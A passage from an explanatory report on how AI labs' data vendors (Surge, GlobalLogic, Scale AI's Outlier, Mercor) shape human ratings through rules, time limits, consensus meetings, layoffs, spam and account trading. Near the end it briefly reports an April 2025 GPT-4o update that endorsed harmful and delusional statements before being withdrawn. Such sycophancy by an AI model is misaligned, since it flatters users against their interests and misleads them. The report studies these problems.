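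If Surge did use such rules for several clients, the labs' chatbots could have come to refuse similar requests without any lab choosing this. A lab that compared its model with a rival's might then take the agreement as a sign that both had set sensible limits.

Outsiders know about both Surge documents only because the company left them publicly accessible. The two documents don't show how many such rules vendors write, or how many of them the labs have approved.

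### How a vendor's guess becomes a rule

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some situations undecided, as contracts for ratings almost inevitably do. For example, a lab's guidelines for medical answers might require "reliable sources", and a rater might ask whether a pharmacy chain's website qualifies. The vendor's project manager could ask the lab, but this might take days and make the vendor look inexperienced. The manager might instead guess that the lab would say no and add a rule against such websites to the project's instructions.

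When a vendor adds a rule, raters see it in the same document as the lab's own rules and usually can't tell who wrote it, so a rater who thinks the rule is silly can't argue that the lab never asked for it.

The lab could catch a bad guess when it inspects the batch, but it probably won't. Suppose the rule changes the label on 2% of items, the lab inspects 100 items, and its inspector questions one in five of the affected labels. The chance that a wrong rule gets through without a question is

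$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{100} \approx 0.67$$

If the manager initially thinks the guess is as likely to be right as wrong, and a correct guess never draws a question, acceptance should raise their confidence only to 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%. In practice, a manager may mistake acceptance for approval. Ten accepted batches would justify 98% confidence if each inspection were an independent chance to notice the problem. But a label that follows the rule may look exactly like a rater's own judgment. If so, the inspector has no reason to question it in any batch, and the manager learns nothing from acceptance, no matter how many batches are accepted.

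Productivity targets can arise in much the same way. A lab may say only how many labels it needs and by when. The vendor divides the work among its raters and adds a margin for rejected labels, and a team lead adds another margin to be safe. If each margin is 25%, 70 passages a shift becomes about 109. The lab can truthfully say it did not set this target, although the target was derived from the volume and deadline it gave the vendor.

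### When filling the gaps helps

Vendors have a good defense for settling details themselves. A lab that answered every question would lose much of the benefit of hiring a vendor. Without a common answer, raters would each make up their own, as the annotators at the gas station would have done with SUVs and ambulances. An experienced vendor may also know more than the client. Surge had presumably seen many raters rely on bad websites before it made its list, and a small lab might be glad to have it.

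Early batches labeled using a vendor's guess can also help a lab work out what it wants, if the lab knows it is a guess. For the pharmacy rule, the manager could deliver the batch with a note giving the rule, its author, the date and the items it affected. The lab could then reverse the rule and have the vendor relabel those items. Raters could also object more safely if their instructions marked the rule as provisional. With a similar note, the worker who asked OpenAI about the ambiguous story would at least have left a list of the labels that depended on the missing answer.

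A lab can also test whether a vendor's rule reflects what the lab meant. It would have two groups of raters label the same sample, one with the rule and one without, then pick out 100 items on which the rule seems to have changed the label. The people who wrote the guidelines would label those items without seeing either group's answers. If they agree with the rule on 70 items, the vendor has interpreted the guidelines fairly well, since chance alone would rarely produce that result. If they agree on only 30, the vendor has been training its raters to get the lab's own standard wrong. Checking only items that the rule seems to have changed keeps the cost down. A random sample would also give a misleadingly good result, because 98 of 100 labels would be the same with or without the pharmacy rule.

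This blind comparison with the lab's staff makes sense only when the lab wants raters to apply its standard. If the lab wants to learn which of two sound answers people prefer, a vendor's rule in favor of detail spoils the labels, even if everyone at the lab likes detail too. The labels would reflect the lab's preference instead of the raters' own, and the comparison would miss the problem because the staff would favor the same answers.

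## Google's raters: time limits, consensus meetings and layoffs

Google buys ratings from several vendors and, like OpenAI in Kenya, leaves pay and working conditions to them. It did this before it had a chatbot. Kirn Gill, who rates Google's search results for the vendor Telus, describes the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the results by how well they meet the user's needs. Raters now judge the answers of Google's chatbot, Gemini, in similar ways. They have described the pressures of this work in unusual detail, mostly through journalists or the union that was trying to organize them.

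### From Appen to GlobalLogic

In 2022, search raters began meeting online with the help of the Alphabet Workers Union. That May, the union published an open letter demanding higher pay for them, according to Michigan Public (2023). Many worked for Appen, a Google vendor. Google had a $15 minimum wage for vendors' staff, but raters did not qualify because their hours were capped (OnLabor, 2024). In February 2023, raters protested at Google's headquarters. Some had earned as little as $10 an hour, and their pay rose to $14 that year.

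By then, workers at Appen and Accenture were also reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, describes work at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour. Google's $83 million contract with Appen ended in March 2024.

GlobalLogic, a California company owned by Hitachi, had already started rating Google's AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Ricardo Levario, who left a career in elementary schools and joined the company in May 2023 as one of its first 25 "super raters". Most super raters have a master's degree or a doctorate. Levario graded and rewrote chatbot answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products. By that summer, GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, then brought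 in staffing agencies to find more.

The agencies, of which AWU-CWA and TechEquity count at least seven, added another layer between Google and some of its raters. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work, according to Business Standard's summary of a September 2025 WIRED report. Recruiters had mentioned the chance of working directly for Google, but half a dozen former workers told The Christian Science Monitor that such opportunities never appeared.

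Shannon Wait, an organizer at the union, estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten vendors. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 of them in January 2025, so a complete account of its practices would cover only about one in seven of these workers.

### Less time to check each answer

For a Guardian investigation published in September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers. They said the time limit for tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, and that a supervisor had told raters to "just get the numbers done". One rater was under pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. According to Futurism, she imagined someone newly diagnosed looking up what she was editing.

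Halving the time allowed can reduce checking by more than half. Suppose a rater needs five minutes to read an answer and fill in the form, plus two and a half minutes to check each factual claim. They can check ten claims in 30 minutes but only four in 15, because the reading and the form still take five minutes. If an answer contains ten claims, one of them false, and the rater picks which ones to check at random, the chance of finding the false one falls from 100% to 40%.

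Some raters had even less time. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. A Telus worker who reviewed YouTube videos said a task with a five-minute estimate paid for five minutes, however long the video was. Other Telus raters reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, a rater who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would earn $7 an hour.

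The study surveyed 160 people, and 69% had to meet such time estimates. More than half of this group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and were recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The results therefore don't reliably show how common the problem is among Google's raters.

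It isn't clear who set the time limits. Another Digitive worker remembered "the guy in charge of all rating projects for Google" telling raters at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, "because we don't have this project yet". If he worked for GlobalLogic, the company was probably using its raters' speed to compete for more work. Google could then have received more rushed ratings without asking for them.

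Time pressure can also lead raters to take their opinions from the model they are supposed to be judging. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said that raters who didn't know something were told to "just ask Gemini" instead of spending an hour on research. A rater who does this on the ibuprofen question is using Gemini to check its own answer. If Gemini makes a factual mistake in 10 of 100 answers, and repeats seven of those mistakes when raters ask it about them, raters who rely on it will find only three. Google will then see an error rate of 3% instead of 10%.

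### Changing guidelines and a 97% target

Workers also told the Guardian that guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad or unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters received almost no training but had to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that didn't cover many of the answers they saw.

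A rater can miss a target that high just by hearing about an update late. Suppose a revision changes the correct label on 10% of items, and a rater hears about it after finishing 40 of the day's 100. Four of those 40 labels will follow the old rule, so even if all the others are correct, the rater scores 96% and misses the target.

If the reviewer missed the revision, the rater loses points for following the current rules. A rater who wants to stay above 97% therefore has a reason to find out which version the reviewer is using. Google receives a batch that mixes two standards and can't separate them unless someone recorded which version each label followed.

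Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic told its content moderators not to ask each other too many questions. This could make their labels more independent, since under the theory of yes-men, employers should also avoid letting employees compare notes. But raters who can't ask one another when in doubt depend more on team leads.

### Rating topics outside a rater's knowledge

GlobalLogic's raters had long been allowed to skip questions they lacked the expertise to rate, such as those about coding or math. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that under new guidelines, raters could no longer skip such questions. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes both versions.

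Google defended this rule, whereas OpenAI had distanced itself from the disputed target at Sama, and Anthropic from the list at Surge. Google said raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that a spokesperson also said the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

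That defense works if raters score style and accuracy separately and can leave accuracy blank. It is weaker if they also have to say which answer is better overall. Suppose 100 raters see the ibuprofen question and 40 of them know enough about drugs to judge it. Of those 40, 32 choose A. Under the old rule, the other 60 skip the question, and A wins with 80% of the vote. Under the new rule, those 60 judge the parts they understand. Answer B is friendly and well laid out, so 42 choose B and 18 choose A, which makes the overall vote a tie at 50 each.

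Google can recover the 80% and also learn which layout people like by analyzing the 60 labels with notes separately. If it pools all the labels, the new rule eliminates the clear majority for the correct answer.

The old rule had problems too. Specialist questions received fewer ratings, and raters could skip tedious items by claiming not to understand them. The rule also relied on raters to recognize what they didn't know. A rater at Cynet, another of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about an answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The rater called this "completely false". But in a 2013 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably helps and said doctors should consider it. The answer may still have overstated the benefit, but a rater this confident would not have skipped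 the question under either rule.

Sending difficult questions to specialists would avoid most of these problems. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the earlier policy encouraged raters to pass such items to someone who knew more. But vendors don't always use their specialists' expertise. A scientist with a PhD said their employer had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same work as everyone else.

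### What a consensus meeting does to a disagreement

Workers told the Guardian that two raters label the same item separately and, if their labels differ, meet to agree on one. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

On the ibuprofen question, suppose the first rater looks up the drugs, finds the warning and chooses A. The second likes the detail in B. They meet, the second rater insists, and the first gives in. If the vendor keeps only the final labels, this is what remains:

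| | What happened | Final record |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's label | A, then B | B |
| Second rater's label | B | B |
| Evidence about the drugs | The first rater found a warning | Missing |
| Reason for the change | Pressure from a colleague | Missing |
| Agreement | None until the meeting | 100% |

The final record looks like two independent judgments in favor of B. The original disagreement would have been more useful to a lab, because disagreement on a medical question is a good reason to ask a pharmacist.

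Discussion can also raise accuracy. The first rater might have shown the second the warning and changed their mind. Whether meetings help depends on how often the rater with the correct label prevails. Suppose two raters are each right on 75% of items, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 56.25% of items, both will be wrong on 6.25%, and they will disagree on the remaining 37.5%. If w is the share of disagreements that the correct rater wins, accuracy after the meetings is

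$$0.5625 + 0.375\,w$$

If good evidence usually wins and w is 0.8, accuracy rises to about 86%. If the more forceful person wins and is right only half the time, accuracy stays at 75%, so the second rater adds nothing. If confident people tend not to have checked, w might be 0.3, and accuracy falls to about 68%. The final agreement rate is 100% in all three cases, so a lab can't use it to judge whether the meetings are helping.

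A vendor could estimate w by saving the first labels and having specialists judge a sample of the disagreements without seeing who won. The only direct evidence on GlobalLogic's meetings is one worker's description. It shows that bullying can happen but gives little indication of how often, and people who lose arguments may remember them as bullying even when the other person was right.

Time limits could make matters worse. If a meeting counts toward a rater's productivity, the rater loses the least time by giving in quickly. Raters who often meet the same colleague could also learn that colleague's tastes and adjust their first labels to avoid a meeting. The vendor would then see fewer disagreements and might conclude that its raters were improving.

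If ten raters meet to settle on one label for a question of taste, the lab pays for all ten but learns only the label they agreed on, even if the discussion is polite. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) warn that reducing several ratings to the most popular label hides how divided people were. An item that six of ten people call toxic gets the same label as one that nine of ten do. In simulations based on real ratings, they found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten.

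### Layoffs and complaints to the labor board

On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. About two weeks later, the company announced a policy on "social spaces", which Fraizer describes as a ban on using the channels during working hours. In its complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize, the union says the policy prohibited talk about wages but allowed other topics unrelated to work.

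A recording described in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) supports the union's version at least in part. In the recording, a manager encourages employees to share memes but says pay and days off are "more of a one-on-one thing". Levario complained to Hitachi the day after the meeting and lost his job the following Monday. He said GlobalLogic told him he had violated the policy.

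GlobalLogic also fired Michael Bailey, a super rater. When managers announced heavier workloads, he had remarked that it would help to have his laid-off colleagues back. At a disciplinary meeting, a manager told him his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect. Bailey recorded the meeting and shared the audio in a private chat for union members, and GlobalLogic dismissed him after a manager got into the chat. A third worker lost her job after warning colleagues that new management duties could affect their right to join the union.

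The number of raters was also falling, from about 1,800 in January 2025 to 1,400 in May, according to Fraizer. In September, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. AFP puts the number at almost 250 and says the layoffs came after several workers had complained about pay gaps. If GlobalLogic still had 1,400 raters, it cut roughly one in six. The timing alone doesn't show that GlobalLogic was punishing workers for complaining, since vendors also cut staff when a client needs less work.

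Google said the people who lost their jobs worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Alphabet. It had said much the same in February, adding that it audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct.

The labor board has published no decision on GlobalLogic's conduct. The union filed its first case on February 18, 2025, alleging coercive rules and retaliation, and amended it in May. The docket for NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) shows that the case was still open in December 2025. The union filed a second case of the same name (2025) on May 30, over a dismissal, and the docket lists it as open. For much of 2025, the board had too few members to issue rulings. In a separate dispute, NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026), Google has contested a finding that it is a joint employer of contractors at Accenture.

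### Whether fear changed the labels

There is good evidence that GlobalLogic's raters were afraid, but little that fear changed how they rated answers. Rachael Sawyer, who worked on filtering hateful and violent content, described a "culture of fear" in which people learned they had been laid off when their logins stopped working. The three firings that Fraizer describes followed conversations about pay, workloads and the union, and none followed an unpopular rating. The worker who complained of bullying in consensus meetings did say that labels were changed, but the pressure came from a colleague.

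Fear seems to have had a clearer effect on what raters said and how fast they worked. A Digitive worker with post-traumatic stress disorder felt unable to complain about disturbing material for fear of being let go. Another called the time estimate "the almighty driver", especially because of the layoffs. Both reactions could make labels worse, since raters make more mistakes when they rush and bad guidelines stay in place when nobody reports them.

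Layoffs don't necessarily push raters toward the expected view. The scientist with a PhD said their employer let people go at random, whether they did a good or a bad job. If that is true, matching the reviewer doesn't help a rater keep the job, and the rater has less future income to lose than in the earlier removal example because the job may end anyway. But workers seldom know how a vendor chooses whom to let go. Only 14% of those surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Workers who are unsure of the standards may try to do well on every measure they know about, including agreement.

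GlobalLogic may have the data to test whether fear of layoffs makes raters agree with reviewers more often. It could compare the first labels given before and after a round of layoffs by raters who kept their jobs, using difficult items for which specialists had established the right answer. If the raters agreed with reviewers more often afterward but were no more accurate, fear would be a plausible explanation, provided the guidelines, timers and mix of tasks hadn't changed at the same time.

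### What Google's reply leaves open

When reporters asked about the no-skipping rule and later about the Guardian's findings, Google replied that ratings "do not directly impact" its algorithms or models. It said that in aggregate they are one helpful data point for measuring how well its systems work. This fits Gill's account of comparing two versions of the search engine, and it means one bad label probably does very little harm.

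The reply is about ratings, but some GlobalLogic workers also wrote or edited text. Levario rewrote answers and drafted instructions for training, and the rater who had the bladder cancer questions was editing text. A model can learn directly from text that people have written or corrected. A Digitive worker on Google projects described rating "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". If Google uses such judgments to build an automatic rater that helps train Gemini, people's ratings affect the model indirectly.

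Combining many ratings removes random mistakes, but not those that raters share because they had the same timer or all asked Gemini. Shared mistakes can affect the public even if Google uses ratings only for testing. Suppose Google compares a new version of Gemini with the old one, and careful raters would prefer the new version on 46% of questions. The new version writes longer answers with more mistakes. Hurried raters miss some of these mistakes and prefer the new version on one in eight of the questions where careful raters would prefer the old one, which raises the new version's share to about 53%. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the new version's lead would seem safe and Google would release the worse version. Having specialists repeat about 400 of those comparisons without a timer would probably be enough to reveal the mistake.

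## Scale AI's gig platforms: unnamed clients and unidentified workers

Google also bought training data for Bard from Scale AI, the San Francisco vendor that had supplied some of OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT. According to the Pulitzer Center, Scale launched a website called Remotasks in 2017 to recruit people around the world for labeling tasks. In 2023 it added Outlier, whose contributors write questions for chatbots and judge the answers. Unlike GlobalLogic's raters, who knew they were working on Google's products, many people on Scale's platforms don't know which lab they are working for. Scale has also sometimes not known who was doing the work, whereas GlobalLogic knew who its raters were.

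### Spam in the Bulba Experts program

Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale ran a program called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems. "Bulba" was the code name for Bard. Google was paying for specialists, and the tasks often called for an advanced degree. In June 2025, the magazine Inc. reported what some contributors had submitted instead, using internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes the report. Scale's staff called the worthless submissions spam, a term that covered gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", presumably explanations that contributors had copied from a chatbot. (OpenAI's contractors at Mercor later faced suspicions of the same thing.)

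ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor who told Inc., "They had no authentication at the beginning." A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved work, said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required.

Reviewers noticed the spam. So much of it was AI-written that Scale advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. But there were too few people to track down every spammer, and many still got paid. Some whom Scale caught used a VPN to hide their location and came back. The queue manager said the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group. If each submitted ten tasks a day and each task took five minutes to review, checking them all would take about 83 reviewers working eight hours a day.

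Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This is partly compatible with the former workers' accounts, because Scale could have paid for a task and thrown it out before delivery. But if Scale paid a spammer because nobody had noticed the spam, a later and better check would have had to catch it before delivery. Google's records of rejected batches might show how much got through, but they aren't public.

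ZeroGPT is also of little use for preference comparisons, because a contributor who asks ChatGPT which answer is better and enters "A" leaves no text to test. A contributor who reads both answers carefully may look more suspicious if they explain their choice in stiff textbook English.

### Exposed files and mistaken bans

The same month, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale documents, totaling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that they included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, and that outsiders could edit some of the files. Although nobody has reported that it happened, a contributor who wanted easier work could have changed a rule in an editable manual, and others would have followed it as if it came from the client.

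Scale took steps to hide its clients from the people working for them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with workers at Outlier and its competitors, lists Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun among Outlier's code names. Most workers don't know who is behind them. A language specialist said it was "strictly forbidden to discuss our suspicions".

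Other exposed files were about the workers. Business Insider found lists that sorted people into good workers and those suspected of "cheating", and a separate file in which nearly 1,000 people were listed as mistakenly banned. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

The list of mistaken bans shows that Scale's own staff knew the bans were catching people who had done nothing wrong. It doesn't show what share of bans were mistaken, since that depends on the total. A thousand mistakes would be far worse in 2,000 bans than in 50,000. The list also includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

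Even an accurate cheating detector can remove more honest people than cheats when most people are honest. Suppose a platform has 10,000 contributors, of whom 500 cheat, and its software catches 90% of the cheats but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 450 cheats and 475 honest people, so if the platform removed everyone flagged, just over half would be honest. If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each case before closing the account, and cleared 80% of the honest people but also 10% of the cheats, 19% of those removed would be honest. The reviews would take about 154 hours, or roughly a month for one employee.

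A vendor that knows its raters can ask one of them about a strange label. A platform with a huge number of raters it doesn't know relies more on what software can measure, and closing an account is quicker than investigating it. Some honest raters, such as those who travel or share an internet connection with relatives, are more likely than others to lose their accounts. If the software also treats disagreement with other raters as a warning sign, it will flag a rater who looked up ibuprofen and chose an answer few others did.

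Workers often can't find out what they did wrong. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned $20 to $30 by comparing pairs of chatbot answers for around three days. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. An undated workers' petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that hundreds of people have lost accounts and earnings in this way, without warning or appeal. Outsiders can't check how many of these people broke a rule.

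*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some raters break the rules by keeping several accounts, so that they can go on working if one is suddenly banned. If a lab asks for three raters per item and one person gives the same answer from two of the three accounts, that answer wins the majority vote whatever the third rater chooses. The matching answers also raise the agreement rate.

### The trade in worker accounts

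Scale tried to keep spammers out by excluding whole countries. Memos and guidelines that Inc. obtained called for rejecting or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Remotasks closed its Kenyan operation in March 2024. Outlier also pays different rates in different countries, so people in poorer countries have reason to want someone else's account, both to get access and to earn more.

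For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as traders in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Someone called Felix, who used a Kenyan phone number, offered to open an Outlier account for a Spanish persona they had invented, and asked for an address, a phone number and a photo ID. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic seem to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a VPN. The reporters stopped after Outlier sent a text message to the Spanish phone and asked for the ID. Felix claimed to prepare ten such accounts a day.

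The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid $100 in two installments, but the seller asked for another $50 and they never received the account. When they advertised for someone to work on a Romanian account for 40% of the earnings, they spoke to six people from Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account was already paying 50%. Another, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts.

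The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never worked on a traded account. But some of the Kenyans supplied images of the accounts they said they had used, and Business Insider separately identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. This evidence is enough to conclude that the trade in accounts exists, but not to estimate what share of any lab's labels comes from it. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and promptly investigates suspicious accounts.

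A rater using a borrowed account can still produce a good label. One of the Kenyans offered skills in math, chemistry and biology, and the solution to an equation doesn't depend on where the rater lives. Borrowed accounts are a bigger problem when a lab wants to know which answers Canadians prefer or what advice a licensed pharmacist would give, because the lab may give the label weight for a nationality or qualification the rater doesn't have.

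The account's owner also acts as another boss to the person doing the work. Owners lose their share of the income if Outlier closes the account, so they want labels that pass review. The worker gets half the pay or less and can't easily dispute a rejection without drawing attention to the arrangement. Both have more reason than an ordinary rater to favor the answer reviewers expect.

Banning a country can raise the share of cheats among its remaining workers. Suppose 1,000 people in a country use a platform and 100 of them cheat. After a ban, 80 of the cheats return through proxies, but only 45 of the 900 honest workers do. The platform has fewer cheats than before, but their share among the workers from that country has risen from 10% to 64%.

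### Identity checks and screenshots in 2026

Outlier has grown to more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by the privacy group noyb. Scale AI advertises "verified domain experts" to clients, and verification now involves more than a text message. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes policies that let Scale collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements. Some projects use a tool that captures contributors' screens about once a minute. Contributors switch it on themselves and may refuse, but then they can't do paid work on that project.

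According to Scale's notice of August 2026, automatic detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless image in 100,000, a rater monitored for 20 hours a week over 50 weeks would produce 60,000 images and have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Most alarms probably don't end in suspension, but raters can't know which ones will. Someone comparing the ibuprofen answers may avoid opening a second window to look up the drugs, in case the software flags it as cheating.

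In October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over repeated identity checks, third-party trackers and unanswered requests for personal data. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and keep payments accurate. As of early November, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law.

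Repeated face checks should make accounts harder to rent, but an owner can still pass a check and then hand the work to someone else. The checks also can't show whether the person doing the work has read both answers.

Workers haven't learned as much about their clients. The Guardian interviewed ten people who had worked for Outlier, most of whom were still accepting assignments (Down, 2026, *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*). They had used ChatGPT and Claude, or data from Meta, in their tasks, and some thought they might be training Avocado, a Meta model. One wondered why anyone needed labeled pictures of dead animals. Another task involved collecting photos of people from social media. One worker found this unsettling and tried to use only photos of celebrities. This could have spoiled the data if the client wanted a model that recognized ordinary people, but the worker had no way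 of knowing what the client wanted.

### Guessing what an unknown client wants

Raters who don't know the client or the purpose of their work can still learn from rejections, but these often come without a usable explanation. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch they had spent two hours on a document in which Outlier's system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, never worked out what the other was, and risked losing the entire payment when the timer ran out.

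Suppose a rater on a comparison project wonders whether the client likes long answers and starts out thinking it equally likely either way. If the client does, reviewers overturn 60% of the rater's choices of a short answer. If not, they overturn 20%, for unrelated reasons. After one rejected short choice, the rater should be 75% sure that the client likes length, and after two in a row, 90% sure:

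$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.9$$

This reasoning is sound, but it will mislead some raters. Even if the client has no preference, 4% of raters will see their first two short choices overturned, so 400 out of 10,000 would wrongly infer a rule favoring long answers. They may never discover the mistake, because once they choose only long answers, they stop seeing what happens to short ones.

Workers also trade tips in WhatsApp groups, where others can mistake one person's bad luck for a rule and follow it. Forbidding workers to talk about the client doesn't solve this, and mostly stops them from correcting one another in places where the vendor could see the mistake and explain what the client meant.

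A client could remove much of the guesswork by telling raters what the answers are for, without naming itself. A rater who was told "These answers are for members of the public with no medical training, and a dangerous error matters more than style" would know how to choose between the ibuprofen answers. A client may not want to reveal even that much about an unreleased product, but it could usually say who will read the answers and which mistakes are worst.

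### What anonymity protects

Hiding the client's identity can make ratings more honest. Suppose a lab tests its chatbot against a rival's, and raters who don't know which chatbot wrote which answer would prefer the lab's on 48% of questions. If they know the lab is paying and switch one in 20 of their choices for the rival to the lab, its share rises to 50.6%, and the lab would think its model had won.

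A code name prevents this only if the task itself doesn't identify the client. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) recounts Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr, and knew the work was for Meta. When raters compare two models, hiding which model wrote which answer would be more useful than hiding who ordered the test.

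Raters can benefit from anonymity too. Someone who finds a lab's preferred style annoying, or its policy on hateful speech too lenient, may be more willing to say so in their ratings if nobody can connect those ratings to them. Outlier's raters have little of this protection because, although the lab may not know their names, Scale keeps a record of their work and can close their accounts.

A vendor could verify raters without letting reviewers see who they are. One department would check each rater's identity and qualifications and assign them a number for each project. Reviewers would see only that number. They could send labels back, but only a separate team could remove a rater, and only for evidence of cheating, which would not include an unpopular label. The lab would still learn that a pharmacist had rated the answers about ibuprofen, which is all it needs to know about the rater.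 This wouldn't help much if another team removed people for low agreement, since raters would soon learn that they could still be removed for unpopular labels.

### After Meta's investment

In June 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. Google and Scale parted ways soon afterward, according to Landymore, and OpenAI told the Guardian that it had stopped working with Scale that same month. In October 2026, noyb still listed both among Scale's customers, perhaps because it was using older information. A lab's guidelines show what it is building and where its model does badly, so Meta's competitors had reason not to send theirs to a company that Meta half owned. But the reports about spam and open files also came out in June 2025, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the splits.

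Google remained a client for more than a year after the period the Bulba documents cover. Perhaps Scale's safeguards kept most of the spam away from Google, or Google knew about it and thought the rest of the data was worth having, or Google never found out. A vendor's executives could conclude that a year of bad submissions may hurt its business less than one public reason to doubt the vendor.

A vendor that finds a bad batch after delivery has to decide whether to tell the lab. Let a be the chance that the lab leaves if the vendor reports the problem, d the chance that the lab discovers it without being told, and b the chance that it leaves after such a discovery. If the vendor cares only about keeping the client, it should report the problem when

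$$a < d\,b$$

If a is 10% and b is 60%, the vendor does better by reporting spam only if the lab has more than a one-in-six chance of finding it. Spam that looks like ordinary work is hard to find, so the vendor will often be safer saying nothing.

Labs can leave a vendor fairly easily. SOMO, a Dutch research group, links Amazon to 18 suppliers of data work and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Tech Policy Press quotes SOMO's investigators as saying that several contracts let the big companies "shop around". The threat of losing a client encourages a vendor to do careful work, but also to keep quiet when the work goes wrong. It may also encourage unnecessary bans of raters, because a worried client can count removed accounts more easily than it can judge how thoughtful the remaining raters are.

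A lab with several vendors can also discover problems on its own by sending the same 200 items to two of them and asking specialists to examine the items on which the labels differ. This raises d, though it won't reveal mistakes that both vendors make. To lower a, the lab could agree not to end the contract over a problem that the vendor reports within, say, two weeks, provided the vendor redoes the work at its own expense. The lab could still reduce its orders if the reports kept coming. It would also have to ask for reports of mistaken bans, since a vendor reporting spam would otherwise have no reason to mention the honest raters it removed.

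## OpenAI's contractors at Mercor: undisclosed review criteria and removal

Contractors who review ratings for OpenAI may not use AI-detection tools such as ZeroGPT, which Scale advised its supervisors to use on suspicious text. They have to recognize a chatbot's writing by eye, and they may not tell the rater what made them suspicious. These rules come from internal documents that the news site 404 Media obtained in September 2026. Two of the contractors it interviewed worked for Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals to train chatbots.

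### Rating real conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), 404 Media's first report, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real people's ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, then rate and criticize the replies. Internal documents show that OpenAI wants them to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less likely to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. The contractors also train it not to talk about itself as if it were a person.

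OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o produced replies that endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and the company withdrew it after four days, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Paid raters are a sensible remedy, because a user may enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant, while a rater with no stake in the plan can judge whether it deserves the praise.

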